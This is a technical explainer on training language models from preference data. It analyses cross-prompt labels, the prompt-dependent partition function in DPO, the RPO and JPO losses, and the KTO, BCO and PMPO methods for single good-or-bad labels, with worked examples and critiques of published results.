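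A reward model could also learn the wrong thing from differences between prompts, an error that within-prompt comparisons avoid. Suppose hard questions get long answers that tend to be poor. Cross-prompt labels would then train the model to score long answers lower, even though the longer of two answers to the same hard question may be better.

The best-of-500 results address much of this concern. All 500 responses answer the same prompt, so a reward model that had learned only how easy each prompt is would give them all the same score and choose at random. The models trained on cross-prompt labels chose better responses than those trained on within-prompt labels, so they must have learned something about what makes one response better than another to the same prompt. For each test prompt, Shen and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of the 500 responses matched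 the golden model's, and cross-prompt labels generally improved the match.

The "similar" condition is the most informative because the two responses to each prompt were almost equally good, so the cross-prompt labels mostly reflected differences between prompts. Training on these labels still helped the reward models pick good answers within a prompt. Apparently, features that distinguish well-answered prompts from badly answered ones also distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same prompt. For example, if a refusal is worse than an answer to a different prompt, it is probably also worse than a helpful answer to the same prompt.

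However, the golden model both supplied the training labels and graded the selected responses. If the golden model wrongly prefers long answers, a reward model that learns the same preference gets a better grade. A stronger test would train on cross-prompt labels from people and have other people judge the selected responses.

### From cross-prompt labels to pairs for DPO

A developer can use cross-prompt labels with DPO by training a separate reward model first. The procedure has three steps:

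1. People compare responses to different prompts.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. This is valid because a reward model's scores don't have to satisfy DPO's normalisation constraint.
3. The developer uses the reward model to pick within-prompt pairs from newly generated responses in the usual way, and trains on them with ordinary DPO.

Any error in the reward model's estimate of a prompt's level shifts all the scores for that prompt equally, so it cancels in the last step along with the prompt term. The reward model only needs to rank answers to the same prompt, which is what the best-of-500 and ranking tests measure.

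The first step needs only one response per prompt. Bansal and colleagues mention this as an advantage for languages with little data, such as Kalamang, where a second response may be hard to obtain. The third step requires more responses, but the language model can generate them, and no person has to judge them. If the model writes the language badly, though, even its best responses may be poor.

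The procedure loses some of DPO's simplicity because it brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to replace, although it still avoids reinforcement learning. If the reward model misranks two responses to the same prompt, that pair is mislabelled in the DPO data. If a strong language model supplies the labels anyway, the developer can ask it to compare two responses to the same prompt instead. The procedure is most attractive when people have to make the judgements and each prompt has only one response.

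Each step is standard, but Sun and colleagues and Shen and colleagues stopped after selecting responses. They didn't train a DPO policy on the resulting pairs. Bansal and colleagues skipped the reward model and trained a policy directly on cross-prompt labels, using a loss that compares the joint probability of each prompt and its response.

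## What happens when a DPO-style loss compares across prompts anyway?

Two methods from 2024 compare responses to different prompts in a DPO-style loss. Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) leaves out the prompt terms and gives less weight to pairs with dissimilar prompts. Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) scores each response together with its prompt, which makes the leftover term cancel. Both did better than DPO in their own papers' tests, but the tests don't show that comparing across prompts was the reason.

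### Comparing everything in a batch

In a training batch of $M$ prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, DPO makes $M$ comparisons, one for each prompt. RPO compares every chosen response with every rejected one, which makes $M^2$ comparisons. Yin and colleagues arrange these in a contrast matrix, with a row for each chosen response and a column for each rejected one. The diagonal contains DPO's within-prompt comparisons, and the other entries are cross-prompt comparisons. With unpaired data, the numbers of rows and columns can differ, and no entry has to compare two responses to the same prompt.

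Each entry has a weight that depends on how similar the two prompts are. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the distance $d_{ij}$ between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 for identical prompts and about 1 for unrelated ones. The weight, the score and the loss are

$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}},\qquad s_{ij}=\omega_{ij}\big[\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r(x_j,y_{l,j})\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma(s_{ij})$$

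The weights in each row add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, so a low value concentrates it on the most similar prompts. (The formula in the paper has the cosine itself in place of the distance, which would favour dissimilar prompts, but the code uses one minus the cosine.)

Yin and colleagues give the example of the prompts "Explain the concept of photosynthesis" and "Describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth". They argue that a poor answer about sunlight should also count as a poor answer about photosynthesis. But their loss uses the probability of the sunlight answer given the sunlight prompt, so the prompt term doesn't cancel. It would cancel if the loss used the probability given the photosynthesis prompt, because this would then be an ordinary pair with one response taken from another prompt.

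### Do similar prompts have similar partition functions?

Yin and colleagues list RPO's assumption that $Z(x)$ is constant across prompts as one of the method's limitations. They defend the assumption by arguing that similar prompts should have similar partition functions, and that for dissimilar prompts, the small weight $\omega_{ij}$ shrinks the effect of the difference.

The appendix that sets out this argument mistakenly multiplies the policy's probability by $e^{Z(x)}$ instead of $Z(x)$. Its leftover term is therefore $\beta\omega_{ij}[Z(x_i)-Z(x_j)]$ when it should be $\beta\omega_{ij}[\log Z(x_i)-\log Z(x_j)]$. For prompts A and B from the earlier example, the difference in brackets would be 97.3 instead of 3.19. Reading $Z$ as $\log Z$ throughout the appendix corrects the formulas without changing the argument.

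Giving a pair with dissimilar prompts a small weight reduces its influence on training but doesn't correct the comparison. The weight multiplies both the gap between the implicit rewards and the leftover term, so the error stays just as large relative to the signal.

Similar prompts don't reliably have similar values of $Z(x)$ either, because $Z(x)$ depends on how often the reference model gives good answers, which a small change in wording can alter. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0, with $\beta=0.1$. The reference model solves "What is 17 × 24?" 90% of the time and the same question with two eight-digit numbers 1% of the time. An embedding model would probably place the two questions close together, but their prompt terms, $\beta \log Z(x)$, are 0.99 and 0.54. The difference is nearly half the reward gap between a right answer and a wrong one.

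Lee and colleagues found a related effect when they sorted 1,500 instructions into three groups by quality and sampled several responses to each. Both the best and the worst responses earned higher rewards when the instruction was good than when it was poor. Two prompts on the same topic can therefore differ in level because one is vague. Unrelated prompts can also have the same level by coincidence. Yin and colleagues didn't measure how closely similarity between prompts tracks similarity in $Z$.

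### RPO's results

Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The win rate is the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the chosen answer in the data set. Each processor handled a batch of eight prompts. The table also shows the weights each scheme would give if all eight prompts were unrelated.

| Method | Weight of the within-prompt pair | Weight of each cross-prompt pair | Win rate |
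|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 72.26% |
| RPO, uniform weights | 0.125 | 0.125 | 68.36% |
| RPO, extra weight on the diagonal | 0.80 | 0.03 | 69.92% |
| RPO, similarity weights ($\tau=0.5$) | 0.51 | 0.07 | 78.52% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that only comparisons between related prompts are useful. But a random batch of eight dialogues will often contain no closely related prompts. The similarity weights are then the same as diagonal weights with 0.51 on the diagonal instead of 0.80. Those weights lie between two schemes that both did worse than DPO, yet similarity weighting did 6 points better than DPO. If similarity explains the gain, all of it must come from the few batches that do contain related prompts.

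The differences may also be partly chance. The gap between 72.26% and 78.52% is 16 prompts out of 256, or about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. These answers came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. When the model sampled its answers instead, RPO led by 1.8 points at a temperature of 0.3 and 2.7 points at 0.7.

Other tests give RPO more support. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, the same model scored 38.88% with RPO and 30.84% with DPO, a gap too large to be sampling error. On the dialogue data, RPO led DPO by 5.1 points with LLaMA2-7B and by 9.4 with LLaMA2-13B. With LLaMA2-7B, Yin and colleagues also tried three embedding models at three temperatures each, and all nine combinations beat DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, RPO led by only 1.2 points.

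They also ran an unpaired version, separating the chosen and rejected responses and shuffling them before forming batches. With Mistral-7B, it had a win rate of 75.00% on the dialogues and scored 31.24% on AlpacaEval 2, barely more than DPO. With LLaMA2-7B, it did worse than DPO, at 61.33% against 63.67%.

The win rate rose with batch size, from 71.48% with two prompts per processor to 74.60% with four, 74.61% with six and 78.52% with eight. Yin and colleagues' explanation requires related prompts, which a larger batch is more likely to contain. But a larger batch also gives the policy more examples per update, and when the prompts are unrelated, it lowers the weight of each within-prompt pair from 0.88 to 0.51. They compared all four results with a DPO model trained at a batch size of eight, so the test doesn't show how much DPO itself gains from larger batches.

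### What do the extra comparisons add?

RPO's loss treats a response chosen for one prompt as better than a response rejected for another, even though no one compared the two. Bansal and colleagues found that annotators agreed with this ranking in only 52% of such comparisons. In the earlier example, labellers usually prefer B's worse answer to A's better one, but RPO would usually rank A's better answer higher.

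This does less harm than one might expect. The loss for any pair splits into two parts:

$$-\log\sigma(s)=-\frac{s}{2}+\log\!\Big(2\cosh\frac{s}{2}\Big)$$

The first part is linear in $s$ and rewards the policy for favouring the chosen response. The second part has the same value at $s$ and $-s$, so it favours neither response and only pulls the score toward zero. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits DPO's loss the same way and calls the parts the optimizer and the regularizer.

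With uniform weights, the linear parts of the loss summed over RPO's matrix equal DPO's, apart from a constant factor, because each chosen and each rejected response appears $M$ times with a weight of $1/M$. With similarity weights, the total for each chosen response is still the same, because every row adds up to one. The totals for rejected responses can differ slightly, because a rejected response gets more total weight if its prompt resembles others in the batch.

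The extra comparisons therefore add almost no information about which responses to favour. That information still comes from the original within-prompt labels, and the extra comparisons mainly change the pull toward zero. Leaving out the prompt terms also does little damage, because a leftover term is a constant in the straight-line part of the loss and disappears when the loss is differentiated, while a small weight keeps its effect small in the other part. For a pair with a weight of 0.07, the difference of 3.19 between the prompt terms of A and B changes the score by only 0.22. That shifts the factor in front of the gradient from 0.50 to 0.44 or 0.56, depending on which response was chosen.

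RPO is therefore not a real test of cross-prompt labels. It would be closer to one if it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a log, since users may give more thumbs-up on easy prompts. The ratings would then carry information about the level, and the missing prompt terms would matter more.

The weaker pull toward zero could explain some of RPO's gain, because it resembles a lower $\beta$. DPO's win rate rose from 58.59% to 64.85% to 72.26% as Yin and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.1, and they didn't test lower values. But uniform weights weaken the pull even more and gave the lowest win rate, which counts against this explanation. (It is unclear which uniform weights they used, because the text gives $1/M$ but the printed code uses 1 when it has no embeddings.) Testing DPO with $\beta$ below 0.1, and RPO with its similarity weights shuffled among the cross-prompt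 pairs, would help settle this.

*Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the same group's follow-up for image generators, removes the confusion with $\beta$ by multiplying the whole loss for a pair by its weight instead of putting the weight inside the logistic function. It reports that this works better. The gains over DPO in matching human preferences were small. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score from one reward model was 27.37 for RPO and 27.23 for DPO. The DPO models came from earlier work, so the two methods may also differ in other details of training.

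The best score on that measure came with a temperature of 0.01. At that setting, increasing the distance by 0.1 cuts a pair's weight by a factor of 22,000, so cross-prompt pairs probably had almost no influence. High temperatures worked better on a different task, in which every chosen image was in the style of Van Gogh and no rejected image was. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 5 reduced the statistical distance between the model's images and the target images from 31.96 to 13.25. The assumed labels are correct for any two prompts on this task, because the style makes an image better whatever it shows.

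### Responses outside the data can absorb the difference

Training on real cross-prompt labels with DPO's loss does not necessarily break down, because unseen responses (those missing from the data) can gain or lose whatever probability the labels require.

Take prompts A and B again, but let the reference model give each of the four seen responses a probability of only 0.001. Unseen responses make up the other 99.8% for each prompt. With $\beta=1$, the policy can now multiply the probability of each seen response by $e^r$:

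| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 2 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| A, worse | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A, all unseen | not in the data | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| B, better | 5 | 0.001 | 0.148 |
| B, worse | 4 | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| B, all unseen | not in the data | 0.998 | 0.797 |

The implicit rewards of the seen responses now equal their real rewards, so the policy correctly predicts all six comparisons among them, including those across prompts. The loss is as low as it can be given the noise in the labels.

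The policy can still be wrong. Training raised the probability of B's worse answer from 0.10% to 5.5%, only because that answer beat the answers to A. If B's unseen responses all had a reward of 4.5, the optimal policy would have lowered that probability to 0.06%. The loss does not reflect this error because the data contain no comparisons with unseen responses.

DPO has this freedom even when both responses answer the same prompt, because its loss depends only on the gap between them. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which each response appears in only one pair and the model can set the probability of every response separately. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, provided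 each chosen response keeps some probability, however little. The policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on responses that never appeared in training. A higher $\beta$ can delay this outcome but doesn't prevent it.

Something similar happens in practice. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on the Anthropic dialogues with ordinary DPO. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less probable, and that of rejected responses fell by 26.35. Unrelated responses also became much less probable, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. The lost probability therefore went mostly to what the model was already likely to write. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also observed a shift toward responses outside the data.

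Some remedies limit this freedom. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two seen responses roughly constant. In its example, three responses have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label marks the second as better than the first. DPO can lower the probability of both, which makes the unseen third response more probable. With the penalty, the second response gains roughly as much probability as the first loses. Guo and colleagues instead treat all unseen responses as one "hyper response", which is easy to include in the regularizer because its probability is one minus the total for the seen responses.

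Such a penalty would prevent the policy from fitting cross-prompt labels. If the two seen responses to each prompt had to keep their combined probability of 0.002, the policy could only move probability between them, as in the original two-response example. Unseen responses prevent conflicts in DPO's loss across prompts, but only because they let the policy change in ways that the labels don't justify.

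### JPO: one partition function for all prompts

JPO avoids the contradiction by giving the model another quantity to adjust. A language model can assign a probability to the text of a prompt as well as to a response. The joint probability of both is $p(x,y)=p(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. Bansal and colleagues replace the response's probability in DPO's loss with this joint probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1,y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1,y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_2,y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

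(Their printed formula omits the minus sign.) Splitting each joint probability into its two factors shows that the score of a response is its implicit reward plus a correction for the prompt:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If both responses answer the same prompt, the corrections cancel and JPO becomes DPO, as Bansal and colleagues prove. They don't derive the loss from a reward objective, but one can do so by following DPO's derivation with joint probabilities. Let the model choose a distribution over prompts and responses together, and apply the KL penalty to the whole of it:

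$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\big)$$

This is the same problem as before, except that the pair $(x,y)$ takes the place of the response. The solution is therefore

$$p^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{x,y}p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,Z(x)$$

The sum now runs over prompts as well as responses, so $Z$ is a single number. Solving for the reward gives

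$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every prompt and response, so it cancels in any comparison, which makes JPO's loss valid for cross-prompt labels.

Adding up $p^*(x,y)$ over all responses to one prompt gives the new probability of that prompt:

$$p^*(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z(x)}{Z},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z$$

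The correction in JPO's score is therefore the prompt term, up to a constant that all prompts share. Dividing $p^*(x,y)$ by $p^*(x)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, which is DPO's optimal policy. The model answers each prompt as it would under DPO, and the prompt probabilities absorb the differences in reward level between prompts.

In the original example, suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability. $Z$ is the average of 4.19 and 101.5, or 52.85. The optimal model gives A a probability of 0.04 and B a probability of 0.96. The corrections are −2.534 for A and 0.653 for B. The score of A's better answer is $0.566-2.534=-1.968$, and that of B's worse answer is $-0.620+0.653=0.033$. The scores differ by 2, as the rewards do, so JPO correctly predicts that labellers prefer B's answer 88% of the time.

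### The price of training on prompts

The joint objective lets the model increase its reward by assigning higher probability to prompts that have good answers. In the example, it ends up assigning B 24 times the probability of A. Although a user supplies the prompt and the model only has to answer it, training the model to change the prompts' probabilities can also change its answers, because the same network computes both prompt and answer probabilities.

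Changing the probability of the prompt can also be an easier way to fit a label than changing the probability of the response. Suppose a Reddit post has 300 tokens and its summary has 30. Raising the log-probability of every token in the post by 0.01 changes the score as much as raising it by 0.1 for every token in the summary. The network could fit many labels by making posts more or less probable, and learn little about summarising.

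This is more likely with the data of Bansal and colleagues, because their cross-prompt comparisons include only one response per prompt. A response can win because it is good for its prompt or because the prompt has good answers in general, and these labels alone can't separate the two. Within-prompt labels can separate them, because the correction cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Features that many prompts share can also help, as they do for reward models.

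Research on instruction tuning, in which a model learns from written demonstrations, gives some idea of how training on prompts affects a model. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) varies the weight of prompt tokens in the loss and finds that the best weight depends on several factors that often conflict, so training on prompts is not always harmful. But instruction tuning only makes prompts more probable, whereas JPO also makes the prompts of rejected responses less probable, and those may be ordinary requests.

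### JPO's results

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on two data sets, the Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic-Helpful, and then trained it with each method. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had supplied the preference labels, also judged the results. It compared the models' answers to 500 unseen prompts with the data sets' reference answers. The win rates are averages over three training runs and three sampling temperatures. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad.

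| Method | TL;DR | Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on the summaries and by 3.3 on the dialogues, and did better at every sampling temperature. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of prompts alone, so the gain on the dialogues in particular could be due to chance.

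JPO also had about twice as many labels in these runs. For the summaries, DPO trained on 7,200 within-prompt labels, and JPO trained on those plus 7,700 cross-prompt ones. Bansal and colleagues repeated the summary test with JPO given only as many labels as DPO, half of each kind. JPO's win rate was 71.9%, still 4.2 points above DPO's. With cross-prompt labels alone, it was 71.7%. So little of the gain came from the extra data. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much, since the win rate changed by less than a point between 4,000 and 9,000 cross-prompt comparisons.

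The result with cross-prompt labels alone is the most interesting, because the model was never trained on a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. It must have learned what makes a summary good from features that recur across posts. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues found for reward models.

KTO's result on the summaries weakens the case for JPO, though. KTO beat DPO by 3.7 points there, apparently without any cross-prompt labels, so much of JPO's lead may reflect a weak result for DPO rather than the value of comparing across prompts. This doesn't explain JPO's lead on the dialogues, where KTO did no better than DPO.

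The experiments also don't show that the correction for prompts matters. Bansal and colleagues don't report a comparison between JPO's loss and DPO's loss, which leaves the correction out, on the same cross-prompt labels. If both did equally well, the unseen responses would be absorbing the differences in level, and training on prompts would be unnecessary.

They did test JPO on general instructions, where it beat DPO by 1.8 points on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2. For this test, they paired chosen responses with rejected responses to other prompts in UltraFeedback and assumed the chosen ones were better, as RPO does, rather than collecting new labels. The derivation above doesn't cover such labels, because they reflect how each response compares with the other response to its own prompt, not the difference in reward between the two paired responses.

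No one appears to have published a replication or a direct successor of RPO or JPO for language models in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for both still comes from the original papers' experiments with LLaMA 2 and Mistral-7B, 2023 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

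## Can a model learn from single responses marked good or bad?

Yes, several methods train directly on unpaired data, such as a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and they matched or beat DPO in a number of tests. But the two best-known methods compare every response with a single threshold, regardless of its prompt, so the missing prompt term affects them too.

### KTO: gains and losses

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size.

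Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this idea into a loss for language models. The outcome is the response's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, and the loss for one example is

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\beta z_0)\big] & \text{if the response is marked good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta z_0-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big] & \text{if it is marked bad}\end{cases}$$

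Here $\beta z_0$ is the reference point. Training pushes the implicit rewards of good responses above it and those of bad responses below it. The push is strongest at the reference point and falls to 7% of its maximum at a distance of 4 in either direction. DPO instead gives the most weight to the most badly misranked pairs.

The weights $\lambda_D$ (desirable) and $\lambda_U$ (undesirable) correct for an unequal number of good and bad examples, $n_D$ and $n_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend

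$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32$$

If a log has nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down and $\lambda_D=1$, then $\lambda_U$ should be between 6 and 9. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, the KTO paper suggests giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones.

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for the prompt. Estimating it properly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead takes the $m$ examples that the program processes together and gives each prompt the next example's response. The question about the sky might get the list of career ideas. The estimate is

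$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

where $y_{m+1}$ means $y_1$. All $m$ examples share this number, and the program treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because the matching ones were often selected for being very good or very bad, so their implicit rewards are unusually large or small. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

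### BCO: a classifier whose score is the implicit reward

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats the task as ordinary classification. Its method, BCO, trains the policy so that the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ predicts whether a response is marked good or bad. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta-\delta)$ for a good response and $-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_\theta)$ for a bad one, where $\delta$ is a threshold.

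The link to DPO is a short piece of algebra. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})=1+e^{b-a}+e^{-a}+e^{b}\;>\;1+e^{b-a}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-b)\;>\;-\log\sigma(a-b)$$

Let $a$ be the implicit reward of a chosen response and $b$ that of a rejected one. The left side is then the classifier's loss (with $\delta=0$) and the right side is DPO's, so lowering the classifier's loss lowers an upper bound on DPO's. This doesn't prove that the two losses have the same minimum.

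The upper bound is closer to DPO's loss when the extra terms, $e^{-a}+e^{b}$, are small. Subtracting $\delta$ from both implicit rewards leaves DPO's loss unchanged but changes these terms, which are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between $a$ and $b$. Single responses aren't paired, so BCO instead sets $\delta$ halfway between the average implicit reward of the good examples and that of the bad ones. Jung and colleagues call this the reward shift.

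### Learning from only good or only bad examples

KTO and BCO normally use both labels. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive a method, PMPO, that can learn from either one alone. They look for the policy that is most likely to produce a good response. Let $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a response is good. By Bayes' rule, the reference model's good responses have the distribution

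$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{Z_x}$$

where $Z_x$ is the share of the reference model's responses to the prompt that are good. The policy then learns to imitate $q$. With only good examples, this means raising their log-probabilities.

For bad examples, they replace $p(\text{good})$ with $1-p(\text{bad})$. The policy should now imitate all of the reference model's responses except the bad ones, which leads to the objective

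$$\max_\pi\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term lowers the probability of bad responses, and the second keeps the other responses close to their original proportions. Without the second term, nothing would determine where the lost probability goes. To use both labels, PMPO adds the log-probability of good responses, weighted by $\alpha$, and weights the terms for bad responses by $1-\alpha$.

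In the exact derivation, $\kappa$ is one divided by the share of a prompt's responses that are bad, so it differs between prompts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a constant, which they set to 2 for learning from bad responses alone. That is correct when half the responses to each prompt are bad. If 90% of the responses to a hard prompt were bad, the best policy under this objective would still give bad responses 80% of the time. This error arises because every prompt counts equally. If the bad responses from all prompts were averaged together, prompts with more bad responses would count for more, and a constant $\kappa$ could be exact.

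### One threshold for all prompts

If a good response to one prompt must be above a threshold and a bad response to another must be below it, the good response must have the higher implicit reward. This compares responses across prompts but leaves out the prompt terms. The inequality that links BCO to DPO also allows such comparisons, because it holds for any $a$ and $b$, whether or not the responses answer the same prompt. BCO's loss is therefore an upper bound on the DPO loss over every pairing of a good and a bad example, much like RPO's matrix with uniform weights.

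Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch. To see why this matters, suppose users mark a response good when its reward is above some cutoff $c$. The reward is the implicit reward plus the prompt term, so the condition becomes

$$\hat r(x,y)>c-\beta\log Z(x)$$

The correct threshold is low for an easy prompt, which the reference model already answers well, and high for a hard one. Richemond and colleagues show that, with a squared-error loss on single responses, one constant recovers the optimal policy if the prompt term is the same for every prompt.

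Calculating KTO's $z_0$ exactly for each prompt would not solve this, because $z_0$ is a KL divergence, which can differ from the correct threshold. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt lowers the correct threshold by 10 but doesn't change the optimal policy or its KL divergence from the reference model. The correct threshold can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence.

The objection applies less to PMPO because PMPO has no threshold for implicit rewards, and $q$ sums to one for each prompt separately. But when people provide the labels, "good" still implies a common standard for all prompts. When a reward model provides them, Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid needing a common standard by comparing each score with a baseline for its own prompt, such as the average score.

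### An easy prompt and a hard one

In the earlier example, prompt A's answers have rewards of 2 and 0, and prompt B's have rewards of 5 and 4. If a response gets a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(r-3)$, A's answers get one 27% and 5% of the time, and B's get one 88% and 73% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the correct thresholds are $3-1.434=1.566$ for A and $3-4.620=-1.620$ for B.

The table is for unlimited ratings and a single threshold of 0, about halfway between the two. Each number is the probability the trained policy gives to the better answer.

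| Prompt | Optimal policy | KTO | BCO, reward shift only | BCO with prompt weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hard) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| B (easy) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The better answer remains the more probable one throughout. But with a single threshold and no prompt weights, the policy gives it too much probability on the hard prompt and too little on the easy one.

Now suppose users mark both of B's answers good and both of A's bad. DPO could not use either prompt, because neither has a preferred answer. On B, the classifier's loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's even split, so the labels do no harm. On A, the even split gives the highest loss, 1.39 for the two answers together, and putting all the probability on either answer gives the lowest, 1.10. The policy therefore settles on one of the two, though the labels don't show which is better.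 A real model could also move the probability to responses that nobody has rated.

The last column of the table shows the effect of BCO's second technique. Jung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is good at writing and bad at coding, so that its thumbs-up come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly from coding prompts. BCO multiplies the loss for each bad example by

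$$\frac{p(\text{thumbs-up}\mid x)}{p(\text{thumbs-down}\mid x)}$$

A small classifier estimates this ratio from an embedding of the prompt. If 10% of coding responses get a thumbs-up, each bad coding response has a weight of 0.11, so 90 bad responses count as much as 10 good ones. The threshold no longer has to separate writing from coding. If all the responses to a prompt were bad, the weight would be zero and BCO would ignore them. KTO's $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can't adjust the weights for each prompt because they balance the data set as a whole.

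Jung and colleagues tested the prompt weights on the language model StableLM-2-1.6B. Most of the good examples came from one kind of task and most of the bad ones from another. When only a quarter of the prompts had both a good and a bad response, training with KTO or unweighted BCO made the model worse at the task that supplied most of the bad examples, while training with weighted BCO made it better at that task. This fits the example, where the hard prompt causes the harm.

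### The argument for KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the assumption that a good-or-bad label is weaker than a preference but much cheaper to collect, so that having more labels would make up for the weakness of each one. KTO also did well on the same data as DPO, and they offered several explanations for this.

KTO largely ignores examples far from the reference point. If the policy has made a supposedly good response very improbable, the label may be a mistake, and KTO avoids fitting it. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* acknowledges that the method may also ignore difficult but correct examples, and suggests a lower $\beta$ and longer training to compensate.

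Another explanation is that DPO and KTO handle disagreement between labellers differently. Suppose 60% prefer one answer and 40% another. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's best policy favours the minority's answer if the reference model made it more than 58 times as probable as the majority's. KTO's update, with equal weights, always moves toward the majority's answer. But RLHF's optimal policy would favour the same answer as DPO's, as in the case raised by Yang and colleagues, so this is a difference in aims more than a flaw in DPO.

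Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that equivalent reward functions, which differ only by a function of the prompt, can give different amounts of satisfaction relative to a fixed reference point. They infer from this that preferences leave out something people value. Preferences do leave out the reward's overall level for each prompt, but a policy doesn't depend on that level, and a method that tries to fit it with implicit rewards gets the thresholds wrong.

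"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO when feedback already comes as good or bad labels on single responses, especially if one label is much more common. For preference pairs, it predicts that DPO will work better if the labels are consistent, and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory.

### Results against DPO in 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. The two methods performed similarly on models that had first been fine-tuned on written demonstrations. Without that step, KTO did better on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the models trained with DPO tended to ramble. The methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

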